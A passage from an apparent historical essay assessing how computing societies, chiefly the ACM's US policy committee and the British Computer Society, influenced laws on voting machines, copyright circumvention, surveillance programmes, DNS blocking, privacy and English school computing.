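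The TGDC's *Meeting Minutes (Official)* (2007) record the debate at length. Britain Williams pointed out that banks move billions of dollars a day with imperfect software and no paper. Daniel Schutzer answered from the banking side that a bank records the identity of both parties and can trace a disputed payment, which a secret ballot rules out. Paul Miller, who tested machines professionally, worried that printers made equipment less reliable and poll workers' jobs harder. The IEEE's representative, Stephen Berger, said that the proposal focused all the scrutiny in one place, although people could also swap ballot boxes or destroy paper. Rivest replied that removing a check never makes a system more secure.

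The motion needed eight votes and got six, with six against and two abstentions. In *A Real Shame* (Benlog, 2006), the cryptographer Ben Adida singled out the IEEE's appointee, Berger, for criticism. The two largest computing societies had thus given officials opposite advice, although Berger was only one appointee and nobody had polled the IEEE's members.

A day later the committee unanimously adopted a compromise. InternetNews' *Election Officials Adopt Compromise on Standards* reported that the failed version would have covered machines already in use, but that version's text concerned future certification, as Wagner had said during the debate. The new wording added reassurance. In the TGDC's *Resolutions adopted by the Technical Guidelines Development Committee* (2006), the members found that security concerns did not justify replacing deployed machines, and directed their drafters to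 make sure that all voters could verify the independent record. USACM's letter had reached the members before the first vote, which failed, so it probably did less than this reassurance to get the compromise adopted.

The Election Assistance Commission was slow to act on the recommendation. USACM backed software independence again in public comments in May 2008. That July it nominated Simons to the commission's Board of Advisors, and she joined that year. The board has about three dozen members, and HAVA reserves a few seats for scientists and technologists. The society had also asked for and received a seat on the encryption export subcommittee in 1997. But the board only advises, and vacancies left the commission unable to adopt anything from late 2010 until the Senate confirmed three new commissioners in December 2014. USACM wrote to each of them on 19 February 2015. The commission adopted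 guidelines that require software independence in February 2021, more than fourteen years after Rivest's motion.

### The Holt bills

Holt kept reintroducing his bill, and the version that came closest to passing was H.R. 811 in 2007. USACM had helped make the case for it. Simons and Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, testified for USACM before the House Administration Committee in September 2006, and Wagner and Felten did so in March 2007. Another argument for the bill came from Sarasota County, Florida, where paperless machines recorded no vote for Congress on about 18,000 ballots in November 2006, in a race that the official count decided by 369 votes. Nobody could establish whether the voters had skipped the contest or the machines had lost their choices.

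H.R. 811 would have required a durable paper ballot for every vote in federal elections from November 2008, authorised $1 billion to pay for the change, and obliged states to check the machines' totals by hand. Auditors would have counted ballots in at least 3 per cent of precincts if the leading candidate was ahead by 2 per cent or more, 5 per cent if the lead was between 1 and 2 per cent, and 10 per cent if it was smaller.

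A hypothetical example shows why a close race needs a larger sample. Suppose someone has corrupted the machines in 20 of a district's 400 precincts. If auditors count 12 precincts chosen at random (3 per cent), they have a 46 per cent chance of picking at least one corrupted precinct. With 20 precincts the chance is 65 per cent, and with 40 it is 88 per cent. Overturning a large lead would require corrupting far more than 20 precincts, so even a small sample would probably include one.

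USACM welcomed the bill in a press release on 9 May 2007, after the committee had approved it by 6 votes to 3. The bill had 216 co-sponsors, nearly half the House. Republicans on the committee reported objections from state and local officials in more than 35 states, chiefly that nobody could replace the machines in the 18 months before a presidential election (Committee on House Administration, 2007). In *Essential Revisions to HR 811*, the paper-ballot activists at VotersUnite refused to endorse the bill because machines would still do the initial count from electronic records. The House leadership twice listed the bill for a vote in September but never brought it to the floor (Barker, *Stateside With Rosalea Barker*).

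Holt tried again in January 2008 with a bill that only offered money to states that chose paper or audits. USACM wrote in support. Republicans on the committee backed the bill unanimously on 2 April, but two weeks later most of their Republican colleagues opposed it on the floor, according to CBS News' *GOP Objects To Bill Allowing Recounts*. The bill won a majority but not the two-thirds needed under the fast-track procedure. Holt blamed opposition from the White House. None of his bills became law. The House passed a paper-ballot requirement in 2019, but the Senate ignored it.

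### The case for paperless machines

The strongest objections to paper came from disabled voters. A DRE with headphones let many blind people vote in private for the first time, instead of telling a companion or a poll worker whom they supported. HAVA required an accessible machine in every polling place by January 2006, and blind voters could not read a printed slip behind glass. Jim Dickson of the American Association of People with Disabilities led a demonstration at an ACM meeting in Denver in late 2003, where protesters chanted about civil rights and members of the audience shouted back.

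At first, advocates of paper tended to answer that security mattered to everyone, which was true but did not help a blind voter. The better answer was a ballot-marking device, which offers the same screen and headphones but prints a ballot that a scanner counts and a second device can read aloud. Miller replied that if only disabled people use the device, hardly anyone who uses it can see whether it printed the right names. Rivest accepted the point, which is why the 2006 compromise mentions all voters.

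Officials had practical worries about paper records. Donetta Davidson, an election commissioner, asked the TGDC what a judge should do after a close race if a printer had jammed and the paper showed fewer votes than the machine's memory. In a May 2006 primary in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, roughly a tenth of the paper records that researchers examined were missing, illegible or damaged. Davidson also said that only 39 of some 6,700 jurisdictions had reported problems in November 2006, and that 88 per cent of voters in an exit poll were confident in the count. Those figures are weak evidence of accuracy, since an undetected miscount produces neither a report nor a loss of confidence. The Cuyahoga finding is stronger evidence, but it applies to cheap printers bolted to touch screens, not to the voter-marked ballots that most of the country eventually chose.

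### How far paper returned

Punch cards had faults, but they left a paper record. The share of Americans whose votes left one fell while USACM was writing its letters, from about seven in ten in 2000 to fewer than six in ten in 2006. In 2000 about 12 per cent of registered voters lived in places that used electronic machines, and about 18 per cent in places with mechanical lever machines, which kept only running totals. The electronic share rose to about 29 per cent by 2004 and about 38 per cent by 2006.

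States then began returning to paper records. Nevada put printers on its machines in 2004, California's requirement took effect in 2006, and by the 2008 election more than half of the states required a paper record. Progress slowed for several years. Christopher Krebs, who ran the federal agency responsible for election security, put the share of votes with a paper record at 82 per cent in 2016 and about 95 per cent in 2020. Estimates for 2024 are about 98 per cent. Louisiana was the main exception, along with some counties in Texas, where a 2021 law set a September 2026 deadline for having a paper record.

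Georgia voted on paperless machines from 2002 to 2019 and replaced them in time for the 2020 election. Because the new system produced paper ballots, the state could count about five million presidential votes by hand when Donald Trump disputed his defeat there. The hand count confirmed Joe Biden's win. Sarasota had not been able to check its results this way in 2006.

### Who brought it back

Machine failures are the clearest cause of the first wave of laws. In November 2004 a paperless system in Carteret County, North Carolina, ran out of memory and lost 4,438 votes, more than the margin in a statewide race. The legislature required paper the following year. Florida abandoned touch screens for most voters in 2007, after a disputed election in Sarasota County. Officials in both states were responding to a specific failure and would probably have acted whatever the ACM had said.

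State security reviews by computer scientists also mattered. In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned teams led by Wagner and Matt Bishop, of the University of California, Davis, to examine the state's voting machines. The teams broke into all three systems they attacked, and Bowen sharply restricted the use of DREs. The reviewers worked under contract to the state and had access to source code that a professional society could not have obtained by writing letters.

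Verified Voting worked on this one issue for years, tracked which machines each county used, and lobbied state by state. The ACM, a charity with many other purposes, could not easily have done the same. The two organisations also drew on the same people, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them. Dill testified on electronic voting in 2005, and ACM lists his testimony among its own documents. Simons later chaired Verified Voting's board.

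A second wave of states moved to paper after Russian interference in the 2016 election. Virginia withdrew approval from its paperless machines in September 2017, after hackers at a conference had broken into several models within hours. Pennsylvania told its counties in 2018 to buy machines with paper, and Georgia, South Carolina and Delaware changed over in 2019 and 2020. A federal judge had also barred Georgia from using its old machines after 2019. Congress supplied $380 million for election security in 2018 and $425 million more at the end of 2019. This money helped to replace paperless equipment, much of which had been bought with federal money after 2002. Many DREs were by then more than ten years old and due for replacement anyway.

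Paper voting records would probably have returned about as quickly without the ACM, but they might not have returned without computer scientists. Paperless voting would have sounded like an ordinary improvement, and officials would have had no ready explanation except bad luck for the problems in Carteret County or Sarasota. The ACM made a small but real contribution by giving some of those scientists a title to testify under and a respectable position to cite.

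### Internet voting since 2020

The debate over internet voting that had ended with SERVE revived during the pandemic, as states looked for ways to hold elections without crowds. In April 2020 the ACM's US Technology Policy Committee joined the American Association for the Advancement of Science, other organisations and many experts in a letter warning governors and state election officials that internet voting was not secure and would not be in the foreseeable future. In May four federal agencies, including the FBI and NIST, told states that returning ballots electronically was high-risk even with safeguards. The next month researchers from MIT and the University of Michigan published flaws in a web system that Delaware had been using, and Delaware dropped it. The letter probably helped to keep other states from starting, but officials had more reason to fear ignoring a warning from federal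 agencies.

None of this ended the electronic return of ballots where it was already allowed. About thirty states let at least some voters return a ballot by e-mail, fax or web portal, usually those abroad or in the armed forces and sometimes those with disabilities. Opponents have found it much easier to block a new system than to remove one relied on by a group that has the public's sympathy.

The main American campaigner for internet voting is Bradley Tusk, a venture capitalist and former political strategist, who argues that voting by phone would raise the very low turnout in primaries and so weaken the pull of the parties' extremes. In November 2025 his Mobile Voting Foundation released VoteSecure, an open-source protocol that encrypts each ballot and lets the voter check that it arrived unchanged. Supporters can also point to Estonia, where slightly more than half of the votes in the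 2023 parliamentary election were cast online. In January 2026 a group of computer scientists, signing as individuals like the SERVE reviewers, answered that no known technology makes internet voting safe for public elections. They argued that few voters will check their ballots, that malware on the phone can interfere with the check, and that a voter who finds a wrong vote cannot prove to officials that the system is at fault.

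Computing societies also hold their own elections online, which is reasonable because these elections are unlikely to attract a serious attack. Even so, in November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the cryptographers' learned society, had to discard its annual election. It had used Helios, a verifiable web voting system created by Adida, and had split the decryption key among three trustees, all of whom were needed to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his share, so the association could not decrypt the result and had to run the election again.

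## Privacy, surveillance and copyright law in the United States since 1998

While USACM was writing to county officials about voting machines, it was also contesting the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which affected the ACM's own journals. The act protects the digital locks that music, film and software companies put on their products. Section 1201 forbids people to circumvent such a lock (to decrypt, bypass or disable it without the copyright owner's authority) or to offer the public any technology for doing so. A researcher who breaks a lock only to study it, and never makes an illegal copy, can still violate the section.

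### The Digital Millennium Copyright Act

In 1998, before the Digital Millennium Copyright Act passed, 49 security experts signed a letter warning that it could "criminalize many current university courses and research in information security", according to Communications of the ACM's *The ACM Declaration in Felten v. RIAA*. USACM also opposed the act's circumvention rules. Spafford's *Important item for US subscribers!* (1998) alerted his security mailing list to the bill that July, though he normally avoided political comment. In EFF's *Digital Copyright Bill Threatens Online Privacy and Security* (1998), the EFF and two other campaign groups had already urged people to lobby the House Commerce Committee.

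The bill's supporters had more influence. Verizon's *New Coalition Urges Congress* is a press release from a coalition that included the recording industry and wanted a law to protect copyright online while limiting the liability of companies that provided internet access. In the encryption dispute, rich companies had wanted the same thing as the ACM. This time the access companies settled for protection from lawsuits, which left the researchers with allies who had much less money.

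The original bill would have put encryption research and security testing at risk, and Congress added an exception for each to the final act. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Joint Study on Encryption Research* rightly calls the encryption exception "limited". Researchers must try to get permission beforehand, and a court may consider whether they have suitable training and whether they told the copyright owner what they found. Congress did not adopt a rival bill by Tom Campbell and Rick Boucher that would have punished circumvention only when someone meant to infringe copyright. The experts' warnings probably helped produce the exceptions, since few other people would have noticed the problem.

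### The Felten case

In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a music-industry project, invited the public to break technologies it was considering for protecting recordings. Edward Felten, the Princeton professor who later testified for USACM on voting machines, and colleagues at Princeton, Rice University and Xerox defeated all four watermarks, which are inaudible signals hidden in the music. They declined the cash prize because it required them to keep their methods secret, and wrote a paper. SDMI and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) then threatened the authors, the conference's programme committee and all their employers. The authors withdrew the paper on 26 April 2001, the day they were due to present it.

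Felten and his colleagues would probably have won in court, because the ban on circumvention itself had not taken effect when they did the work. But according to a reply ACM published to a sceptical columnist, legal consultants told Felten's employer that losing could cost an enormous sum, and two people were likely to lose their jobs if the paper appeared.

In June the authors asked a federal court to declare that they could publish. The ACM's Council voted that month to support them. It chose to submit a declaration, which is evidence a judge must consider if relevant, rather than an amicus brief, which a judge may ignore. In *Declaration of The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in Felten v. RIAA*, White (2001), the society's executive director, wrote that the ACM planned to hold a workshop on copy protection that November and publish the papers. He could not tell how great the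 legal risk was. He wrote that the ACM could avoid such papers only by sacrificing its mission, and that authors might censor themselves even if the ACM accepted the risk.

The industry had by then said that it would not sue. In November the government told the court that "scientists attempting to study access control technologies" were not subject to the act. The judge dismissed the case, and Felten's team accepted the assurances and did not appeal, according to EFF (2002). Communications of the ACM had named a Supreme Court ruling against the provisions as the best outcome for the society, and dismissal because of a promise not to sue as the other extreme. The actual result was close to the second, so the declaration set no legal precedent. Felten's team had presented its paper in August, and the ACM's workshop went ahead.

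### The IEEE's copyright form

While the ACM was telling a court that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act endangered publishing, the IEEE added compliance with the act to its contract with authors. A form revised in late 2001 made them warrant that their work would not violate "any proprietary right or the Digital Copyright Millennium Act", which misstated the act's name. McCullagh (2002), in *IEEE says authors must certify papers to be DMCA-violation-free*, forwarded the wording to a mailing list about technology and politics. The IEEE had members in 150 countries, so a cryptographer in Britain had to promise that his work would not violate an American law that did not bind him at home.

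Complaints spread online from 13 April 2002. Two days later New Scientist reported that the IEEE would drop the clause, and Poe (2002) forwarded the story to another list in *IEEE Pauses . . . and thinks!*. Simons asked readers to notice the ACM's "very different approach" in a message that McCullagh (2002) posted as *ACM's Barbara Simons replies to Politech on DMCA-paper policy*. The IEEE announced the change on 22 April. Bill Hagen, its manager of intellectual property rights, said that the IEEE had added the clause to alert authors to the law and that it had proved "much more controversial than expected", according to text a reader pasted under aurelian (2002), *IEEE Drops DMCA Reference in Authors Copyright Form*.

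*IEEE editor replies to Politech post on DMCA-free papers* (McCullagh, 2002) carries a message in which an editor at the IEEE's magazine said the IEEE had planned the removal before the online protest. If so, authors had won it by complaining privately. Either way, the objectors could put pressure on the IEEE because it needed their papers, and no society could put similar pressure on Congress. The IEEE still expected authors to obey copyright law and judge the risk for themselves, much as it had in 1977 when Meyer threatened it over cryptography.

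IEEE-USA later published position papers asking Congress to re-examine the DMCA, and Slashdot readers discussed them under *IEEE Wants Congress To Re-Examine DMCA*. In Princeton CITP's *IEEE Wants DMCA "Clarified"*, Felten welcomed the IEEE's change of mind but said it was "finally waking up" to an issue the ACM had long followed.

### Exemptions for security research

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant temporary exemptions to the act. In the 2003 round, USACM requested an exemption for programs and databases whose locks prevent people from finding security flaws, fixing dangerous bugs, defending patents or teaching. That would have covered a great deal of software, and the office wanted narrow categories with evidence of harm. It turned down the security researchers that year, as EFF recounts, even though the White House cybersecurity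 chief, Richard Clarke, had called for reform the previous October.

Harm to research was hard to document. In February 2003 government staff asked USACM for specific cases, and Spafford (2003), in *Need info*, appealed to university security staff for people who had withheld research and would let him use their names. The same concerns that kept people from publishing also gave them reason to refuse to be named. A clear case emerged in 2005, when copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music discs was found to make customers' computers insecure. Researchers who knew of the flaws had delayed publishing while they took legal advice, and someone else, apparently unaware of the legal risk, published first.

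In 2006 the Librarian allowed researchers to break the protection on such discs. A 2015 exemption covered good-faith security research on consumer devices, cars and medical equipment, and the 2018 round removed most of the limits on which devices qualified. ACM lists short comments from USACM for those two rounds, dated February 2015 and December 2017. These were useful support, but individual researchers, including Felten and Blaze, had made the main requests with help from university law clinics. In 2018 the Justice Department's computer crime section also supported a broader exemption.

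The exemptions cover only the act of breaking a digital lock. They do not lift the separate ban on supplying tools, which was the basis for the RIAA's threat against Felten's paper. In 2024 the Librarian also declined to exempt researchers who test AI models for bias, because the main obstacle was the companies' control over access to their services rather than the copyright act.

### Total Information Awareness

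After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began developing Total Information Awareness (TIA). The system would have searched linked databases of purchases, travel, medical records and other personal information for patterns that suggested terrorist planning. Its head was John Poindexter, a retired admiral whom many Americans remembered from the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s.

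Opposition was well organised before USACM wrote to Congress. On 14 January 2003 a coalition wrote to Congress urging it to stop the programme (CDT 2003). The signatories ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union to the conservative Eagle Forum, according to the ACLU. Senator Ron Wyden moved to cut off the money the next day (Mark 2003, *Wyden*). USACM's co-chairs, Simons and Spafford, sent their letter on 23 January. Simons e-mailed a copy to a journalist at 2.32 p.m. Washington time, saying that the letter was going out that day. The Senate adopted Wyden's limits by unanimous consent the same day.

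The letter cannot have caused that vote. It went to the leaders of the Armed Services Committee, and Wyden had attached his amendment to a spending bill eight days earlier. In the news story *Senate limits Pentagon 'data-mining'*, McCullagh (2003) correctly reported that the ACM "had urged Congress" to limit the programme, but the wording could easily mislead readers about the order of events.

According to the text ACM circulated, USACM had asked for a "rigorous, independent review" of whether TIA could work and what risks it carried. Congress instead required the defence secretary, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence to report on the programme by 20 May, which left its backers to assess it.

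The letter's best argument was a calculation of false alarms. If a system checked each of about 290 million Americans once a month and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 290,000 false alarms a month, or about 3.5 million a year. USACM rounded this to "as many as 3 million". The yearly figure assumes that the errors fall on different people each month. If the same people were flagged every time, the total would be closer to 290,000 people, still far more than the number of terrorists.

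Two months later, the Congressional Research Service took up the point in *Total Information Awareness Programs*, which cites USACM's letter twice and includes an example worked out with help from an ACM member. In the example, DARPA has narrowed the search to a million records, including those of 5,000 terrorists, and the software catches 30 per cent of the terrorists and wrongly flags 30 per cent of everyone else. Investigators would have to check 300,000 people to find 1,500 terrorists, or 200 people for each terrorist found.

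DARPA's director, Tony Tether, answered that analysts would search for templates drawn from past attacks and captured documents, rather than trawl whole databases, and would then apply further checks. Successive checks reduce false alarms if their errors are unrelated, but checks that rely on the same mistaken record would all fail.

In July 2003 the Senate voted to end the funding altogether. *Senate Should Restore TIA Funding* (Rosenzweig, Scardaville and Nguyen, 2003) argued that Congress was abandoning a potentially valuable tool before DARPA had finished the research. Later that month the press discovered that Poindexter's office planned a website on which people could bet on terrorist attacks. Wyden said the site had given him a further incentive, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). Congress closed the office in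 September.

USACM's letter may have helped a little with that second decision, because by then congressional staff had an official document that repeated its argument. But USACM had called data-mining research "needed and welcomed", and Congress stopped much of it. The conference agreement still let the intelligence budget pay for similar tools, as described in a classified annex, according to Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On* (2003) noted that comparable government programmes were continuing. Two reviews came out only after Congress had closed the office. The Pentagon's inspector general, whom Senator Chuck Grassley had asked for an audit in November 2002, reported in December 2003. An outside advisory board, which the Pentagon had announced two weeks after USACM's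 letter, reported in March 2004.

### REAL ID and E-Verify

The September 2001 attacks also revived proposals for a national identity card. Ben Shneiderman, a specialist in human-computer interaction at the University of Maryland, testified about them for USACM that November. Congress never created one, but in 2005 it passed the REAL ID Act, which set federal standards for state driving licences and required states to share their licence databases. Travellers would eventually need a compliant licence or another approved document to board a flight.

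USACM wrote to Senator Lamar Alexander, a critic of the proposed REAL ID Act, on 4 April 2005, according to ACM's archive. Congress attached the measure to a war-funding bill and passed it in May. In June USACM issued a press release on reconsidering it. States had far more power to resist because the act depended on their licence offices. Maine's legislature refused to take part in January 2007, and many other states passed laws or resolutions against the act. The Department of Homeland Security postponed the deadline and, in its final rule of January 2008, cut its estimate of the states' costs from $14.6 billion to $3.9 billion. Airports did not start enforcing the rule until May 2025. The states caused the delay, and no change in the act or the rule traces to USACM's objections.

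E-Verify checks the names and Social Security numbers of new employees against government records to see whether they may work in the United States. USACM witnesses testified on such checks in June 2007, May 2008 and April 2011, while Congress considered making them compulsory for all employers. Workers can lose their jobs because of an error. In 2006 the Social Security Administration's inspector general estimated that 17.8 million of the agency's records had discrepancies that could produce a wrong result. A study for the government found that E-Verify also cleared about half of the unauthorised workers it checked in 2008, mostly because they used someone else's genuine details.

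Congress has not made E-Verify compulsory nationwide, although federal contractors and employers in a number of states must use it. USACM was on the winning side, but so were farmers who depended on migrant labour, civil liberties groups and libertarians. ACM's archive includes an analysis of the scheme by Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, alongside USACM's own issue brief. Proposals to make E-Verify compulsory were usually part of wider immigration bills, which failed because of much larger disagreements. The effect of USACM's testimony is too small to separate from these other influences.

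### SOPA and PIPA

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate targeted foreign websites that sold pirated films and counterfeit goods. Early versions would have let courts order American internet providers to block a site through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a site's name into a numerical address. At the time, engineers were introducing DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to DNS answers so that computers can check whether the answers are genuine.

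Blocking orders conflict with signed DNS answers because a provider obeying an order would have to withhold the signed answer or give a false one. The user's computer could not tell that from an attack, and software built to survive attacks would look for the answer elsewhere, perhaps from a server run by criminals. Five DNS engineers, including Paul Vixie and Dan Kaminsky, published this argument in May 2011.

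USACM had written about an earlier version of the legislation in September 2010. Its letters on SOPA and PIPA, with analyses of the bills' effects on DNS, are dated 17 January 2012. Senator Patrick Leahy had already announced on 12 January that he would reconsider the DNS-blocking provision in PIPA, and Representative Lamar Smith had said the next day that he would remove the one in SOPA. On 14 January the White House also objected to tampering with DNS.

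There is a stronger case that USACM's private briefings had influence. According to Spafford's *USACM and U.S. Legislation*, a senior congressional aide told the committee in mid-January that its meeting had given the staff "the first true understanding of how DNS and DNSSEC worked". This is evidence that the staff took notice, and the meeting may have helped bring about the concession. But the evidence comes from the committee's own account, and Spafford does not say which office the aide worked for or when the meeting took place.

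Supporters of the bills told USACM that millions of jobs depended on intellectual property, that American courts could not reach the worst offenders abroad, and that officials would use the new powers with discretion. USACM did not respond to these arguments and addressed only the engineering, consistent with its claim to speak only as experts. As a result, it had nothing to offer legislators who accepted the technical point but still wanted a law against piracy.

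The bills might still have passed without DNS blocking. On 18 January Wikipedia shut its English pages for a day in protest, thousands of other sites joined, and Google gathered more than seven million petition signatures. Google, Facebook and seven other companies had been lobbying against SOPA since November. Two days after the protest, leaders in both houses postponed the bills indefinitely. Spafford attributed the postponement to both technical problems and political pressure, and expected the issue to return. In January 2025 Zoe Lofgren, one of SOPA's leading opponents in the House, introduced a bill that would let courts order large internet providers and DNS services to block foreign piracy sites.

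### General privacy law

USACM's broadest request was for rules on how organisations handle personal information. Its 2006 recommendations covered data minimisation, consent, openness, access, accuracy, security and accountability. In June 2010 it commented on a draft privacy bill by Boucher, the congressman who had fought the DMCA, but he lost his seat that November. It sent comments to the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission in early 2011. On 1 March 2018 the committee published a statement on preserving personal privacy that covered mostly the same topics as the 2006 recommendations. About two weeks later newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and Congress began to take a general privacy law more seriously.

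Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. A House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but it never reached the floor, mainly because members disagreed over whether it should override stronger state laws and whether individuals could sue. A successor failed in 2024. About twenty states now have general privacy laws, and those of Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island took effect on 1 January 2026.

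The state laws give people rights to see, correct and delete their data, much as USACM recommended. The match is weak evidence of USACM's influence, because its principles and the state laws both descend from the code that Willis Ware's committee wrote in 1973. The laws also had more immediate causes. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, paid to get a privacy measure onto California's 2018 ballot, and legislators hurriedly passed a law that June so that he would withdraw it. Virginia's 2021 law, which several states copied, began with a draft from an Amazon lobbyist, according to Reuters.

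### The five disputes compared

| Dispute | What the society asked for | What the law became | Who else was pressing | Likely effect of the society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMCA | No ban on circumvention for research | Ban with narrow exceptions, widened by exemptions from 2006 | Recording industry for; EFF and individual researchers against | Some, mostly through individual experts |
| Total Information Awareness | Independent review | Limits in February 2003, funding ended in September | Wyden; groups of left and right | None on the Senate's limits, perhaps a little on the defunding |
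| REAL ID and E-Verify | Reconsideration of REAL ID; caution about errors in work checks | REAL ID enforced from 2025; no national E-Verify mandate | States, farmers, civil liberties groups | None that anyone can trace |
| SOPA and PIPA | No damage to DNS security | Bills abandoned | Wikipedia, Google, DNS engineers | Possibly some on DNS blocking |
| General privacy law | Limits on collecting and using personal data | State laws, no federal one | Mactaggart for; technology companies for weaker laws | Very little |

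Timing accounts for several of the weak results. USACM wrote about Total Information Awareness on the day the Senate acted, and about DNS blocking after the sponsors had dropped it. The ACM's slow approval process makes such delays likely. But computer scientists objected to the DMCA in good time and still lost to a coalition with more money. The most convincing evidence of influence after 1998 comes from conversations. An ACM member helped a congressional analyst with a false-alarm calculation, and USACM members explained DNS to an aide who had not understood it. Neither conversation required a public position, so neither would appear in a count of a society's published letters.

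## The BCS and British policy, 1957 to 2026

The ACM has no official standing in Washington and had to persuade policymakers to listen to each argument. The British Computer Society has formal state recognition through a Royal Charter, so its record helps show whether such recognition brings influence. The London Computer Group and an association of scientists merged to form the society, according to BCS's *Who we are*, and it had no charter for its first 27 years.

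### The Royal Charter and chartered status

In June 1983, BCS members voted by 8,468 to 310 to petition for a charter. The total was almost three times the number of votes cast on appointing the society's auditors in 2026. According to BCS, the Privy Council, which advises the Crown, heard the petition on 10 July 1984, and the Crown granted the charter three weeks later.

The charter makes the society a single legal body that can own property and go to court, and commits it to promoting the study and practice of computing for the public benefit. According to BCS's *Our royal charter*, the charter also lets the society award chartered status to IT professionals. In return, the society gave up some control over its own rules; the Privy Council had to approve the changes in BCS's *Bye-laws of the British Computer Society* (2014), for instance. The charter does not oblige ministers to consult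 the society, and it gives the society no authority over non-members.

The best-known award is Chartered IT Professional (CITP). Assessors compare an applicant's work with the Skills Framework for the Information Age, an industry scale with seven levels of responsibility. Applicants must be working at about level five, where people advise others and are accountable for the results. BCS also registers IT technicians and awards the engineering profession's title, Chartered Engineer.

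Few people in British computing hold any of these titles. Chartered members must be professional members of the society, which had 56,244 non-student members in August 2025. About two million people work as IT specialists in the United Kingdom. Even if all those members were chartered and lived in Britain, they would make up less than 3 per cent of that workforce, and the real share is lower because many members have never applied. An employer who insisted on the title would turn away nearly every candidate. The law does not require it for any ordinary software job, and the next section discusses whether it should.

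### Data protection

British officials first sought the society's views on privacy. In 1970, after a backbench MP had introduced a privacy bill, the government appointed a committee under Kenneth Younger, a former Labour minister. Its report of July 1972 set out ten principles for computers that handle personal information, a year before Willis Ware's committee published its code in the United States. They included holding data for a specific purpose and collecting no more than that purpose needs. Younger's committee left the computer industry to adopt the principles voluntarily. Its terms of reference excluded the government's own files.

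A second committee, chaired by Sir Norman Lindop of Hatfield Polytechnic after Younger's death, reported in December 1978. It recommended an independent authority that would write legally binding codes of practice for different kinds of organisation.

The BCS gave evidence to these inquiries and published its own proposals on privacy in 1972, but there is little to show that it shaped the resulting law. The government dropped Lindop's plan for an authority with binding codes. The Data Protection Act 1984 instead made organisations that processed personal data by computer register with a single official, the Data Protection Registrar, and follow eight principles. Those principles closely followed a Council of Europe convention that Britain had signed in 1981. Ministers also had a commercial motive, because countries with privacy laws might otherwise refuse to let data flow to Britain. Under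 the four-step test, there is evidence of notice and of some overlap between what the society wanted and what Parliament passed, but no route to the Act that can be distinguished from the convention's influence.

The Data Protection Act became law on 12 July 1984, two days after the Privy Council heard the society's petition, so the BCS did all its work on the Act without a charter. Later acts, in 1998 and 2018, mostly put European Union rules into British law, which left less for a national society to influence. The society's most practical contribution since has been an examination for a certificate in data protection, which employers often ask for when they hire compliance staff. The society earns fees from it.

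### Computing in English schools

English schools used to teach a subject called information and communication technology (ICT), which in many classrooms meant practising with office software. In 2008 a small group of teachers, academics and people from industry founded Computing at School to bring computer science back to schools. Its leading figure was Simon Peyton Jones, a programming-language researcher at Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory. The BCS hosted the group and provided staff support, and the members wrote a model curriculum. Tom Crick, now the ACM's secretary/treasurer, led the group's branch in Wales.

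By 2011 more powerful critics were making the same complaint. A report for Nesta, an innovation charity, argued that the video games industry could not find enough programmers. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in an Edinburgh lecture that he was astonished to learn that British schools did not teach computer science as standard. On 11 January 2012 the education secretary, Michael Gove, announced that he would withdraw the ICT curriculum. The Royal Society published a critical report on the subject two days later.

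The government asked the BCS and the Royal Academy of Engineering to convene a group to draft a replacement programme, with Peyton Jones as chair. The Department for Education revised the draft before consulting on it in 2013. Schools began teaching the new subject, computing, in September 2014. Children aged five to seven had to learn what an algorithm is, and to write and correct simple programs. Pupils aged 11 to 14 had to use at least two programming languages, one of them text-based, and study methods of sorting and searching.

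By the four-step test, this is the strongest case for any society so far. Ministers knew of the group's work, adopted much of it and formally commissioned the BCS to help write the curriculum that replaced ICT. Some doubt remains about what would have happened without the group. Gove would probably have scrapped ICT anyway, since Google, Nesta and the Royal Society were all pressing him. But he could not have had a workable computer science curriculum so quickly if Computing at School had not spent four years preparing one and built a network of teachers who wanted to teach it. Some of the credit belongs to those volunteers, and to Microsoft, whose employee did much to lead the group.

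The BCS also gained from the reform. In 2013 the department gave it more than £2 million to recruit 400 "master teachers" who would train their colleagues. Because the BCS advised the department to have the subject taught and then took its money to train the teachers, it has a reason to see the policy as a success.

The results are mixed. England has no national computing test at 11 or 14, so most of the evidence comes from GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. GCSE entries for computer science rose from about 4,000 in 2013 to about 90,000 in 2023, and A-level entries, at 18, rose from under 4,000 in 2013 to about 20,000 in 2024. But the government also abolished the ICT GCSE. The two GCSE subjects together had nearly 150,000 entries in 2015, so fewer pupils now leave school with any qualification in the field. Girls make up about one in five computer science candidates, compared with about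 four in ten for ICT.

Schools lacked people who could teach computing. Researchers at the University of Roehampton found that secondary schools taught 36 per cent fewer hours of computing and ICT in 2017 than in 2012. In 2017 the Royal Society described computing education as patchy and fragile, and more than half of English schools did not offer computer science at GCSE. Many secondary schools were academies, which could depart from the national curriculum. The government responded with £84 million and a National Centre for Computing Education, which the BCS initially ran with two partners. Even so, the government recruited only about a third of the trainee computing teachers it wanted in 2022–23 and 2023–24.

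In November 2025 a government review of the curriculum recommended replacing the computer science GCSE with a broader one in computing, and the BCS welcomed the recommendation. The earlier reform had taught many more children to program, which was its main aim. Its designers had expected computer science to be taught alongside digital skills and information technology, but at 16 it largely displaced them.

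### Horizon and the computer as witness

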